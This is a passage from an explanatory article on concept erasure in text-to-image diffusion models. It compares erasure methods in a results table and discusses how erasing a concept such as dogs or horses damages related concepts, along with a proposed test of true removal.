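| UCE | 80.6 | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| ESD | 80.7 | 80.6 | 97.0 |
| TRUST | 94.2 | 76.4 | 98.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 71.5 | 99.4 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 56.1 | 93.5 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 18.0 | 70.8 |

None of the thirteen methods suppressed more than 90 per cent of the target while keeping more than 80 per cent of the related concepts. The last column shows why ordinary measures of damage to other concepts miss this problem. AdvUnlearn kept nearly all the unrelated concepts but lost more than a quarter of the related ones, and that loss would barely change an average over everyday captions, like the one reported for AVCE.

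The damage also grew with the estimated overlap, κ. With STEREO, the model kept 32.0 per cent of related concepts after erasing castles (κ about 0.27), but only 1.8 per cent after erasing dogs (κ 0.89). The activations of related concepts moved 3.4 times as far for dogs as for castles, which is close to the ratio of the two κ values, 3.3. The match may be partly luck, because the group measured the movement at a different layer from κ. The pattern was much weaker for five more targets, including snakes, trees and cars. As κ rose from 0.37 to 0.83, the share of related concepts kept, averaged over four methods, fell only from 65.0 to 58.8 per cent.

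Overlap depends on the model as well as the concept. In SDXL, the estimate for castles is 0.72 instead of 0.27. A developer would therefore have to measure it again for each model, but could do so before erasing anything. The group tested only objects, so the side effects of erasing a style, a person or nudity could be quite different.

Both the theorem and the experiment define erasure by typed prompts, but the problem has a direct counterpart for pictures. Suppose a noisy latent could have come from a horse, with probability p, or from something else. An ideal denoiser's guess at the clean picture is

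x̂ = p · x̂_horse + (1 − p) · x̂_other

A model trained without horses would return only x̂_other. If the latent came from a donkey and p is 0.5, removing horses changes the guess considerably but makes it more like a donkey. Perfect removal would therefore turn some noised horses into donkeys and leave donkeys intact or even improve them. Real edits suppress features of horses instead of computing x̂_other, and donkeys share many of those features.

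The loss of related concepts in the experiment may thus reflect how current methods work more than a limit on what any method could do. A tester could check this by taking a model with horses erased and giving it noised photographs of horses and donkeys with an empty prompt. If the model turned the horses into donkeys and reproduced the donkeys correctly, the edit would be close to true removal. If it turned both into something unrecognisable, the developer would have made the model resist pictures by damaging its ability to denoise four-legged animals in general. No published evaluation of a defence seems to include this test.
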